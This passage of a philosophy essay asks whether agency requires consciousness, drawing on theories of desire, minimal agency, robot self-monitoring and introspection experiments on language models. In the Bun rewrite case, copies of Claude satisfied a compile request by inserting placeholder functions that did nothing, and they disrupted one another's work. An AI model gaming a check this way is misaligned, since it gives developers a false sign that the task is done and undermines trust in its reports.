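One objection is that the directors are conscious. They understand the questions, and the words in the minutes mean something only because people use them to communicate. The firm's "intention" may therefore get its content entirely from people's minds, as a map's content does. Searle could say that the people act and that talk of the firm acting is shorthand. This is plausible for a family business that does whatever its owner wants, but less so for a firm whose decision most of its directors oppose. Still, each director intentionally votes and follows the agreed procedure, so it isn't clear that we need another agent to explain the lease.

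A defender of the requirement could also revise it to require that an agent either have experiences or have members who do. But if the firm can act with content borrowed from its members, it is harder to explain why an agent's states must get their content from its own experiences. Replacing the directors with zombies would remove the conscious members, but we would then have to decide whether zombies can perform acts such as voting.

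The answer therefore depends on whether the phenomenal intentionality theory is true in a stronger form than many of its defenders hold, one that applies to every possible agent and traces all the content needed for action to that agent's own experiences. Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality*, says that the rival assumption, that functional role and causal links can fully explain content, remains widespread but has come under more scrutiny in recent decades. A philosopher who gives up that assumption could still hold that derived content is enough for acting, and so that the zombie fetches its beer.

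## Whether having goals requires feeling anything

When the zombie goes to the fridge, it behaves as though it wants a beer. But it won't enjoy the beer, or mind if there is none, so it may seem odd to say that it wants anything. This thought leads to a second argument that acting requires experience, one that doesn't depend on how beliefs come to be about things:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
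2. If a being has a goal of its own, something matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing.
4. So a being that feels nothing cannot be an agent.

The words "of its own" exclude a thermostat, which keeps a room at a temperature that somebody else wants.

The word "matters" can mean two things. If a woman's garden matters to her in the motivational sense, it moves her to act, for example to get up at six to water it. If it matters to her in the evaluative sense, her life goes better if the garden thrives and worse if it dies. On the motivational reading, the second premise is true almost by definition, because a goal is something that moves a being to pursue it. But the third premise then claims that nothing unfelt can move a being in this way, which is much more doubtful. On the evaluative reading, the third premise is more plausible, but the second needs support, because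 it now claims that only a being whose life can go well or badly can pursue a goal. The argument is invalid if "matters" changes meaning between the premises.

"Feels nothing" is also ambiguous. It may mean having no experiences at all, or having no pleasant or unpleasant ones (none with valence). Someone could see colours and hear sounds with complete indifference, and so feel nothing only in the second sense.

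### Wanting a cup of tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies make up the desire and which merely go with it. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three main answers, based on action, pleasure and a kind of learning.

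According to the most widely held theory of desire, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her some. Dennis Stampe objects with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief may make him so nervous that he serves that way, but he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers avoid the objection by saying that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that producing double faults isn't the function of the player's belief. On either version of the theory, a being without valence can want tea.

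The second theory treats desire as a kind of felt attraction. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. He prefers this to the simpler idea that people are disposed to feel pleased when they believe they have got what they want. Charlotte, in his example, would like to watch an obscure sport again and enjoys imagining it, but she would lose interest as soon as she learned whether she was going to. If Smithies is right, a being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure has no desires.

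Smithies's theory doesn't require a feeling on every occasion. Barbara, another of his characters, is watching the same sport in a bar, but depression has left her numb. She still asks the bartender not to change the channel. Smithies thinks she wants to keep watching, because her depression blocks her disposition to feel pleased without removing it. At most, then, his theory supports the claim that an agent must be disposed to have feelings, not that each act must involve one.

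It may not support even that. On a pure version of Smithies's theory, being motivated to pursue something is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting it. If so, a being might be moved to act without wanting anything in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, according to some philosophers, people can act because they judge something good or obligatory, without any prior desire. A man who visits a tedious uncle out of duty may be an example. He might feel guilty if he stayed at home, but it doesn't follow that he would stay at home if he couldn't feel guilt.

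Timothy Schroeder defends the third theory, on which Nora wants tea if her representations of tea drive reward-based learning, the process that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. He identifies desire with the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which he thinks is the common cause of the other signs of desire. Carolyn Morillo concluded that the same system's activity is pleasure itself. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder, since rats deprived of the system can apparently still enjoy tastes. On his theory, a being without valence can have desires, and so can a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel, which many people find hard to believe. Having a desire in his sense is therefore not enough to make something an agent.

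### An astronomer without feelings

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He takes the name from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans in the series do have emotions. Philosophical Vulcans wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment or lose their tempers, but they might work to advance science or help their families because they judge these goals important. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear or sadness, is about halfway to being a philosophical Vulcan, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

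Suppose a Vulcan astronomer finds that clouds have covered her observatory. She checks the forecast and drives for two hours to a telescope under a clear sky. She thinks the measurement is important for her research, but she won't be pleased if she gets it or disappointed if she doesn't.

Kant seems to have doubted that such a being would do anything. He said that rational beings without the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would "cognize all objects without being moved by them". If he was right, the astronomer would know where the sky was clear but would not go there.

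Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites research, beginning with Kent Berridge's, that distinguishes a brain system for "wanting" from one for "liking" and suggests that each can work without the other. He finds it hard to see why a being with no capacity for feeling couldn't then be motivated. The research doesn't establish this, because the animals in which one occurs without the other are normally capable of both. They might never have come to want anything if they had never liked anything.

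Still, this gap alone does not establish Kant's claim. He would also have to show that a judgement could never produce and guide action as a feeling does in people. If the astronomer's judgement that the measurement is important leads her to plan the drive, keeps her on the road and makes her turn back when she misses the exit, it does both, and on the causal theory of action she is driving intentionally.

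Another objection draws on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across although he has no wish to hear the news or music. According to Chalmers, Smithies thinks that Radioman has no good reason to do this and doesn't really want to, and that nobody would have justifying reasons for action without affect. On this view, a Vulcan's judgement that science is important could only pass on a justification that came from somewhere else. Chalmers answers that the same regress threatens justified beliefs about mathematics, and that Vulcans differ from Radioman because they act for ends they consider important. Even if Smithies is right, it follows only that the astronomer has no good reason to drive to the telescope, and people do many things without a good reason.

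### Acting and having interests

Whether the astronomer acts is a separate question from whether she has interests, so that things can be good or bad for her. Most of the debate about Vulcans concerns their interests. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing one would be roughly as bad as killing a human. The philosopher David DeGrazia disagrees about a similar case. He imagines angels who aim to do what is right but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. He wonders whether "aims" is the right word for what they have, but his main point is that nothing can go well or badly for them. Someone could accept that and still think an angel who pulls a child out of a river has acted.

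A being can also have interests without being able to act. The Weather Watchers that Strawson imagines can't do anything, but they have emotions as well as thoughts, so a long drought could presumably be bad for them.

Experience alone may not give a being interests. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He thinks the blob has no interests because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure whether it has any. If Smithies is right, a being may need something more than experience, such as pleasure or a goal, before anything matters to it.

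Chalmers tentatively suggests that knowledge, friendship and success are valuable for a being only if it is conscious, because only then can they mean anything to it. On this view, a discovery could be good for the astronomer even though it gives her no pleasure, but it might not be good for a zombie. For the sake of argument, however, he allows that zombies have the unfeeling kind of desires that Vulcans have. If he can consistently say both, a being can have a goal even though nothing is good or bad for it, and the second premise is false on the evaluative reading.

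### How a bacterium can have a goal

Zombies and Vulcans can at least think. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, describes a more basic way of having goals that requires neither feeling nor thought. It sets three conditions for being an agent.

An agent must first be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making and repairing its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

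It must also be an active source of its dealings with its surroundings. This doesn't mean that it has to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its flight with small movements. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition with three equations, which in simplified form are

dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E) and Δp = H(S).

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and p stands for some of the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its surroundings change each other. In the third, the system changes those conditions, at least some of the time. A woman who dives off a cliff falls much as someone who slips does, but her own muscles changed her situation from standing on rock to falling freely.

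Finally, the system must regulate these dealings according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A cell can fail to take in enough food and fall apart as a result, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that metabolism's intrinsic goal is "to be".

They apply the conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
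|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell passively taking in or losing water | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium swims by rotating its thread-like tails, called flagella. As it moves, it registers whether the concentration of food is rising or falling, and this affects how often the flagella reverse direction. It therefore tends to end up where there is more food. The food supplies its metabolism, which rebuilds the membrane and keeps the process going. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium has access only to one quantity that rises and falls, not to its own movement through space.

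None of these steps is described in terms of experience. If bacteria turned out to feel something, they would not meet the three conditions any better. The conditions require self-maintenance, meaning a network of processes in which each depends on others and would run down alone. Living things meet this requirement, but Barandiaran and colleagues say that life isn't strictly necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in a similar way. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

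One objection is that this account includes too much. Sweating helps keep the body alive by changing how it exchanges heat with its surroundings, but we don't normally think of sweating as something a person does. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the whole system must do the regulating, not a part that follows its own fixed rule. But sweating responds to the state of the whole body, and the bacterium also relies on specialised parts to find food. It is hard to see how the reply could exclude sweating without also excluding the bacterium's search for food.

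The account may also include too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to require metabolic self-maintenance, which would exclude Block's android, Commander Data, however well he planned. A woman on hunger strike would also seem to fail this requirement, since she regulates what she takes in in a way that damages her body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for psychological and social norms, so they can say that she is sustaining something else, such as her identity as a protester. That is a reasonable description of her, but almost anything a person does sustains some habit or role, so the condition becomes very easy to meet.

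Even with these problems, the account weakens the argument from mattering. Food is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, and neither fact seems to depend on anyone else's purposes. If that is enough for something to matter to the bacterium, and if bacteria feel nothing, then the third premise is false on the evaluative reading too.

### What it costs to keep the argument

A defender of the argument can reply that water is good for a tree but doesn't matter to it. Chalmers allows for this reply by distinguishing full welfare, which means something to the being that has it, from partial welfare, which doesn't. If "matters" refers only to full welfare, the third premise is plausible and the argument is valid. But the second premise then implies that a being can have a goal only if success or failure would mean something to it in experience.

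Support for that claim is hard to find. We explain the astronomer's drive by what she is trying to achieve, what she believes about the weather and how she responds to obstacles, without having to settle whether the measurement will make her life go better. The argument is also valid on the motivational reading, and its second premise is easy to accept, but its third premise is true only if Kant is right about beings who feel no pleasure.

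If the defender says that nothing can matter without valence, he has to deny that the astronomer is an agent, even though she plans the trip, makes it and can explain why. He could say that she only behaves as if she had goals, but then he needs to explain what real goals would add to her behaviour. If he says that experience of any kind is enough, the astronomer can be an agent. But she gets no enjoyment from her measurements, just as the zombie gets none from its beer, so he needs some other reason to say that the zombie has no goals.

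## Whether a machine can have a sense of agency

The zombie at the fridge can tell that it, and nobody else, moved the milk, but it doesn't feel itself moving anything. So we can at least imagine self-monitoring, the ability to tell what one caused from what one didn't, without the feeling of acting. A machine that had only self-monitoring would not have a sense of agency.

Self-monitoring doesn't seem to require a sophisticated mind. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), many organisms, including relatively simple ones, have neural circuits that separate the effects of their own movements from other events. Wilkins and Stathis say in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* that AI researchers study many abilities that depend on this distinction but rarely state it explicitly.

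*From Prediction to Self* (2026) proposes a measure called agency gain, which is the difference in prediction error between two predictive models that are identical except that only one has information about the system's own actions. If a robot's predictions of what its camera will record are off by 10 units without this information and by 4 with it, the gain is 6. A weather forecasting program would have a gain of zero, because its forecasts don't change the weather.

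### Robots that predict or recognise their own bodies

In 2018, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner, in *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*, tested a forward model on a small humanoid robot called NAO. The procedure was roughly this:

1. The robot made 500 random movements of its left arm in front of a blue screen, while the camera in its head recorded about 24,000 images.
2. A neural network learned to predict each image from the previous positions of four arm joints and the change in those positions.
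3. The robot made 20 new movements, each of them once with nothing else moving in view and once with something else moving too, such as a person's hand.
4. The researchers measured how far each actual image differed, on average, from the predicted one.

The error was higher with outside movement in all 20 trials, significantly so in 18. In the other two, the arm probably blocked the camera's view of the outside movement. The average error per trial ranged from 10.5 to 27.1 when only the arm moved, and from 20.9 to 34.0 when something else moved too. A cut-off of 20.8 would have sorted 39 of the 40 recordings correctly, but choosing that figure required seeing the results first.

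A high error means only that the image differed from what the network predicted. A ball hanging motionless in front of the screen would presumably have raised the error too. The network also made its predictions from measured changes in the robot's joints, not from the commands sent to them, so the predictions would apparently have been just as accurate if someone had moved the arm by hand. The patient JD, by contrast, kept track of her hand when she moved it herself but not when someone else moved it.

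A more recent experiment has a similar limitation. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a system to pick out a robot's body in images that also showed a person or a second robot. Nobody told the system which body to pick. It learned from the fact that the robot's current joint positions should match a body in the current image, but probably won't match any body in an image from another moment. It chose correctly in 99.69 per cent of test images with a person and 99.50 per cent of simulated images with an identical robot. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored between 43 and 63 per cent on the same tasks, where guessing would give about 50.

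Chen and colleagues trained a three-dimensional model of the robot's body on the images the system had selected. Using this model, the robot reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When the researchers deliberately mixed up some of the bodies in the training data, the model included ghostly parts of the other body.

But matching posture to appearance is closer to a sense of ownership than to a sense of agency. If a nurse lifted the robot's arm, its joint readings would still match the arm in the picture.

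### The prefilled word

A language model produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Someone who controls the input can therefore write part of the reply themselves. Researchers call this inserted text a prefill. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey tested whether models can tell a prefill from a reply of their own. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he tested.

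In the test, a model reads a sentence and gives the word that comes to mind. The experimenter replaces its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asks the model whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident.

This answer proves little by itself, because a model could work out from the text alone that "bread" was an unlikely reply. So Lindsey changed the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. He found a pattern of activations associated with "bread" and added it as the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and it made up reasons for having thought of it.

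Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching pattern had a larger effect than the pattern for a random word, and adding it only after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its internal state before the word appeared. This closely resembles Wegner's I Spy experiment, in which people who heard "swan" shortly before a forced stop were more inclined to say they had intended the stop.

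The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. In a different test, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials, the success rate that later papers quote, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When he instead asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

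Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that the results may depend on how the prompts are worded. Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

### Attempts to repeat and explain the results

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports replicating the injected-thought result in Qwen-32B, an open-weight model, so outside researchers can examine and alter its network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models could detect that something was wrong but often made up which concept had been injected.

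Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open-weight models that had reproduced the main pattern of Lindsey's injected-thought results, both often classified these trials as injected thoughts too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulated text" as a third option, neither model reliably told the two kinds of interference apart. They conclude that tests like this one don't show that models can introspect, though they don't rule it out.

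Their criticism has less force against the prefill test, which they did not examine. If the model had only detected that something was odd, the pattern for a random word should have worked about as well as the pattern for "bread".

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sometimes prefilled its answer with words such as "Haggis is". They then asked it whether there had been a prefill. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. When G. and Lindsey replaced the model's stored data about the open request with data from a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the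 fifth. They also made this kind of replacement when the model had chosen its own topic without a prefill. In each of the eight areas they tried, at least one timing of the replacement led the model to wrongly report a prefill.

They take this to mean that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the data they replaced also represent the request, so the model might only have checked whether its answer suited the request. Such a model would accept haggis after a request for haggis, and might reject pizza. This can't be the whole explanation, because haggis is also a good answer to the open request, and the model still detected the prefill. But instead of using a stored intention, the model could have worked out afresh which answer it would probably have given. The study is also not independent of the first one, since Lindsey worked on both.

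### How close this comes to a comparator

According to the comparator model, the brain compares feedback with a prediction, and a language model does something roughly similar. Its prediction of the next word determines its output, so one state is both prediction and command, as in predictive processing. The output word then returns as input, and Lindsey suggests that some part of the network compares that word with the earlier prediction.

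The timing is different, however. G. and Lindsey could reverse the model's verdict by changing the stored data after the answer was complete and just before the model assessed that answer. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when asked, so its verdict is more like a judgement of agency formed afterwards than a feeling that accompanies an act.

They also found a process that runs while the model reads and writes. Models trained further to act as assistants predict the next word much more confidently when the preceding text is their own than when another model wrote it. This difference was essentially absent in the smallest models they tested and in models without the further training. It seems to depend partly on an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was. The information that reversed the explicit verdict lay outside this signal, so the two kinds of recognition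 apparently use different mechanisms. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen similarly separated the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the model feels either process.

Singh and colleagues also object that introspection requires a system to represent its own states as its own. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high, and it would often be right without representing its states that way. This is a good objection to calling the results introspection, but the mechanism could still be called a comparator, because a comparator only needs to register a match or a mismatch. If such a simple rule counts as a comparator, though, finding one in a machine gives us little reason to think that the machine feels anything.

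### Agency as an indicator of consciousness

Some researchers instead treat agency as evidence of consciousness. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness, so that people could check AI systems for them. One is agency, roughly the ability to learn from feedback and choose outputs to pursue goals, especially with flexibility when goals compete. Another, which they call embodiment, involves modelling how one's outputs affect one's inputs and using this model in perception or control. They consider a system with more of these properties a better candidate for consciousness, but they do not treat any single property as decisive.

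The NAO robot arguably has the second property to some degree. Lang and colleagues also used its predictions to work out where its arm blocked the camera's view, and used earlier images to fill in the ball hidden behind the arm. Hardly anyone would call the robot conscious on that basis.

The strength of an indicator as evidence of consciousness depends on how much more common it is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones. Suppose we give a machine a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and flexible pursuit of goals is three times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one. If the machine pursues goals flexibly, the odds that it is conscious rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25 per cent. If engineers can give unconscious machines the same flexibility just as easily, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Nobody knows which ratio is right for machines, and the ratio for animals may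 be a poor guide because engineers select directly for success at tasks.

The list also depends on a philosophical assumption. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2023 report and its 2025 successor are conditional on theses such as computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In the paper's illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories one favours and how one reads the evidence. The paper presents this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Das, 2023) accepts the functional indicators of agency but proposes using a different theory, integrated information theory, to monitor what agency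 feels like.

### Whether agency is part of consciousness

Agency and consciousness may be more closely connected if agency is part of consciousness and not merely a sign of it. The French philosopher Maine de Biran described sleep as the suspension of the will, and Edmund Husserl as the relaxation of the will. More recently, Brian O'Shaughnessy and Matthew Soteriou have argued that mental actions, such as directing one's own thinking, are part of what it is to be awake and conscious.

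A stronger version of the view applies to all phenomenal consciousness, including dreams. On this version, everything a person experiences is either a potential reason for her to act or the action itself. The smell of dinner, for example, is a potential reason to go to the kitchen. Experience would then require an agent, much as colour requires something extended in space, even though the concept of colour doesn't include the concept of extension.

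Strawson's Weather Watchers are not a clear counterexample, because they could direct their thoughts even if they could never move. Smithies's blob on the ocean floor, whose only experience is an occasional one of brightness, is harder to accommodate. The brightness gives it no reason to do anything, and there is nothing it could do. A defender has to say that such a blob is impossible, and it isn't obvious why it would be.

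Jakob Hohwy has objected that if scientists use voluntary control to track consciousness, they will find the brain activity that underlies volition rather than the activity that underlies experience. A defender can answer that this doesn't matter if volition and experience necessarily occur together. But the stronger view is only that consciousness requires agency, so there could still be agency without consciousness. If the view is right, we could conclude that a machine incapable of any agency is not conscious, but not that a machine with agency is conscious.

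### Evidence about feeling

Researchers can test self-monitoring by changing what a machine does, or what it has stored, and seeing whether its verdict changes. They can do this without knowing whether the machine feels anything, and a positive result would leave that question open. Lindsey says his findings could arguably support a form of access consciousness but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness.

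According to higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it. Evidence that a language model has a separate process that represents the model's intentions as its own would therefore remove one reason to deny that the model has experiences. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate such a process. Singh and colleagues think researchers could realistically look for one, because they can observe every computation in a language model but not in a brain.

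A model's statement that it feels in control is weak evidence that it does, because its training text includes many human descriptions of that feeling. The statement would be stronger evidence if the model had learned from text without such descriptions and still distinguished, without prompting, between controlling something and feeling in control of it.

Research on people could help too. If cold control theory is right, a hypnotised man controls his rising arm without feeling that he does. Researchers might be able to find what differs in his brain when he raises it normally, and then look for a counterpart in machines. A computational functionalist would accept a silicon counterpart, but someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue would not.

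## Whether an unconscious AI system can be called an agent

Nobody has established that current AI systems lack consciousness, but suppose they experience nothing. We can then ask whether software companies would be wrong to call some of them "agents".

### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that developers use to run and test other programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies at once at the peak, and added more than a million lines of code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

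For each file, one copy translated the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but also released the block immediately. A reviewing copy pointed out that the block would be released twice, and the correction went in before Sumner merged the code.

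About two minutes into the full translation, copies sharing a folder began to set aside, restore and discard one another's unfinished changes. Later, Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile. Some copies met the wording of this request but defeated its purpose by replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with placeholders that did nothing.

Even a late or botched translation is something that somebody does, so the Bun rewrite can count as an action even though some developers doubted that it was finished. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there had been no official release by 27 July. Piirainen listed several promised dates that had passed by mid-August in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*.

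### Applying the requirements

Ginet thinks volitions are experiences, so on his view the copy that reported the memory mistake performed no volition. For Moore, a volition is a bare intention that triggers a simple bodily movement. The copy has no body, but sending text might play the same role as a bodily movement, so the copy could have a volition in something like Moore's sense if it has intentions.

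We would naturally say that the copies of Claude tried to make Bun's tests pass. They kept changing the code in response to failures, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. If trying is being moved and guided by an intention, as Yaffe holds, a copy doesn't have to feel that it is trying, but again it needs an intention.

We assume that the copies have no sense of agency, even if they can sometimes tell their own output from text that someone else inserted. The hypnosis cases suggest that a person can act without feeling that she is acting. But she feels it at other times, and on our assumption the copies never do, so they would fail even the weaker requirement that an agent must sometimes feel itself acting.

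To report the mistake intentionally, the copy also needs states that are about the block of memory. On some theories of content, a being without experience can't have states about anything, while on others the right causal role is enough. The copy can have a goal if a goal is whatever guides its behaviour, but not if having a goal requires being pleased by success. It would fail Barandiaran and colleagues' test for minimal agency if that test requires it to keep itself in existence, though that requirement doesn't involve feeling.

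| Requirement | If the condition involves experience | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Volition | The copy fails | It passes if an intention triggers its output |
| Trying | The copy fails | It passes if an intention guides its output |
| Sense of agency | The copy fails | Doesn't apply, as a sense of agency is an experience |
| States about the code | The copy fails | It passes if its states have the right role or causes |
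| Goals of its own | The copy fails | It passes if something in it directs its behaviour towards a result |

Most of the answers in the last column depend on whether the copy has beliefs and intentions. A philosopher who thinks it has neither can conclude from that alone that it did not act, and doesn't need a separate theory of volition or of trying.

### Agents and moral agents

Many philosophers who say that machines can't be agents without consciousness mean moral agents, beings that are accountable for what they do. Kenneth Einar Himma distinguishes agents from moral agents. He counts dogs as agents because they perform acts, although they can't deliberate about reasons, and he says a sophisticated computer that met the criteria for agency would be an artificial agent. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and Himma thinks both abilities presuppose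 consciousness. He argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame.

Shaming a copy of Claude that can't feel shame would be pointless. But people also blame someone to make clear that he did wrong or to get him to put it right, and it is less obvious that these purposes require him to feel anything.

Semler (2025) lists other sceptics in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" that lack autonomy and can't respond to reasons because they don't feel. Rodogno holds that understanding moral wrongness requires moral emotions. Friedman and Kahn argued in 1992 that intentionality itself requires experiencing psychological states. If Friedman and Kahn are right, the reviewing copy can't report a mistake intentionally. Rodogno's claim doesn't imply this, since a being that doesn't understand wrongness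 could still act, as a dog does.

### List's argument

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system could have free will, and therefore be an intentional agent, without experiencing anything. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does.
2. If we can't explain a system's behaviour well without assuming that it meets these conditions, that is good evidence that it does.
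3. Some AI systems may be like this.
4. None of the conditions requires experience.
5. So an AI system could have free will without experience.

List defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to be achieved. Some critics say that language models have neither and merely produce text that statistically fits what they were given. He replies that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of where places are and when events happened.

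The second condition seems hard for a computer to meet, because its exact physical state may settle what it does next. List answers that alternatives exist at the level at which we describe something as an agent. Given only that a woman is thirsty and standing at a bar, she might order either of two drinks, even if the state of every neuron settles which. Control requires that an agent's intention make a difference to what it does. Without the intention, the agent would not have acted as it did, and with it, the agent would have done the same in similar circumstances.

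The placeholder functions suggest why someone might explain Claude's behaviour in this way. "They were aiming to make the code compile" is a far more useful explanation than a record of billions of calculations. List doesn't think that chess computers or thermostats have free will, because we can explain their behaviour equally well without mentioning choices.

It is harder to check whether the goal made a difference. The placeholders stopped appearing a few hours after Sumner changed an instruction, directing the reviewing copies to reject code that needed a long comment to excuse it. But the copies that wrote the code may have had the same goal as before and only met a new obstacle.

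A critic could say that it is useful but not true to say that the copies have goals, because they are just running algorithms. List replies that a person is also a physical system, and that describing her cells doesn't make it false to say that she voted for a reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a system running an algorithm can't have goals. It is less convincing if we need to mention goals only because the calculations are too long for us to follow, since that is a fact about our own limits. But that may also be why we mention goals when we explain what people do.

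The fourth premise is the most doubtful. List prefers to define agency without assuming anything about consciousness. He acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, and his definition doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who already thinks that beliefs get their content from experience therefore has little reason to accept the premise. List gives everyone else a fairly clear account of what unconscious agency would involve.

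### Semler's argument

Semler defends the more ambitious claim that a robot without consciousness could be a moral agent:

1. A moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.
2. A being could have all four abilities without ever being conscious.
3. Nothing else that moral agency requires depends on consciousness.
4. So a being without consciousness could be a moral agent.

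Semler's argument about the ability to act relies partly on everyday examples. Drivers often press the brake without being aware of it. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, though there is nothing it is like to believe this. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. But the people in these examples are all conscious, so the examples don't count against the weaker requirement that the agent be conscious. Semler also needs the claim that the leading theories of belief don't require experience, and supporters of phenomenal intentionality reject those theories.

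The argument about moral concepts is stronger. A robot that had never felt pain could know that causing pain is bad, that people want their pain to stop and how pain affects their behavior. It could then choose the longer of two routes home because the shorter one would injure a bystander. Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. If we refuse to hold it responsible, we have to explain why its lack of feeling matters when it understands so much else.

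Véliz's reason is that people need some sense of what pleasure and pain are to understand that others suffer, though they don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that having been sad doesn't give someone an understanding of depression, and that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

Neither example fully answers Véliz. A person who can't imagine an octopus's pain may still understand that it is bad because she has felt pain herself. To test the objection properly, we would need a being that understood morality but had never felt anything, and Semler admits that no such being is known to exist. Semler therefore makes a modest claim, at least to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. That seems fair for moral concepts, but it is less clear for action, where the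 argument assumes a disputed view about belief.

### Other ways to fail

Even if agency doesn't require consciousness, current AI systems may not be agents. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that they can't act intentionally because they lack mental states, whether we understand these as internal representations or as whatever best makes sense of behaviour. List, by contrast, thinks we have good reasons to see many AI systems as having beliefs and desires. Neither thinks a system must have experiences to be an agent. Semler completed the thesis in January 2025, more than a year before the Bun translation, so this conclusion may not hold for newer systems.

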